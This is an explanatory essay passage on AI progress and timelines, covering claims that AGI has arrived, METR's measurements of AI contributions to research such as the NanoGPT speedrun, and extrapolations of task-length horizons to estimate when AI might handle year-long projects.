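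OpenAI's leaders now say that the programme is succeeding. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may look back and decide AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model. His wording fits a gradual arrival with no clear date, though he has a commercial interest in the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Astra nearly completed, said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the test's closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

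Small steps can add up quickly when they come often. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. The average improvement was

33^(1/82) ≈ 1.044,

or 4.4 per cent. Nobody had to find one great idea. METR used the contest to compare the cost of human and machine research, and estimated very roughly that people spend $2,500 worth of work on each 1 per cent gain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The best two managed gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and even they were cheaper than people only for budgets of up to about $3,300. In mid-2026, then, AI could contribute small steps to this kind of research, while people still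 had the advantage in longer efforts.

AI's contribution inside the companies may be larger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's work probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic withheld parts of the analysis, including the part on possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how long the faster pace might last.

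Whether gradual progress takes years or decades depends on which of these trends continues. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a model's 16-hour horizon would have to double seven more times to cover a one-year project. If it keeps doubling every four and a half months, as it has recently, that would happen in late 2028. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, it would happen in 2030. If progress slowed to one doubling every sixteen months, the pace Kurzweil gives for hardware, it would happen around 2035.

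Those dates are for well-defined software tasks at a 50% success rate. Suppose that in messy, ordinary work the horizon is one hour and doubles once a year. Reaching a one-year project would then take eleven doublings, until about 2037. That is within the lifetime of most people now working in AI and well before Kurzweil's 2045, but his 2029 date would be eight years too early.
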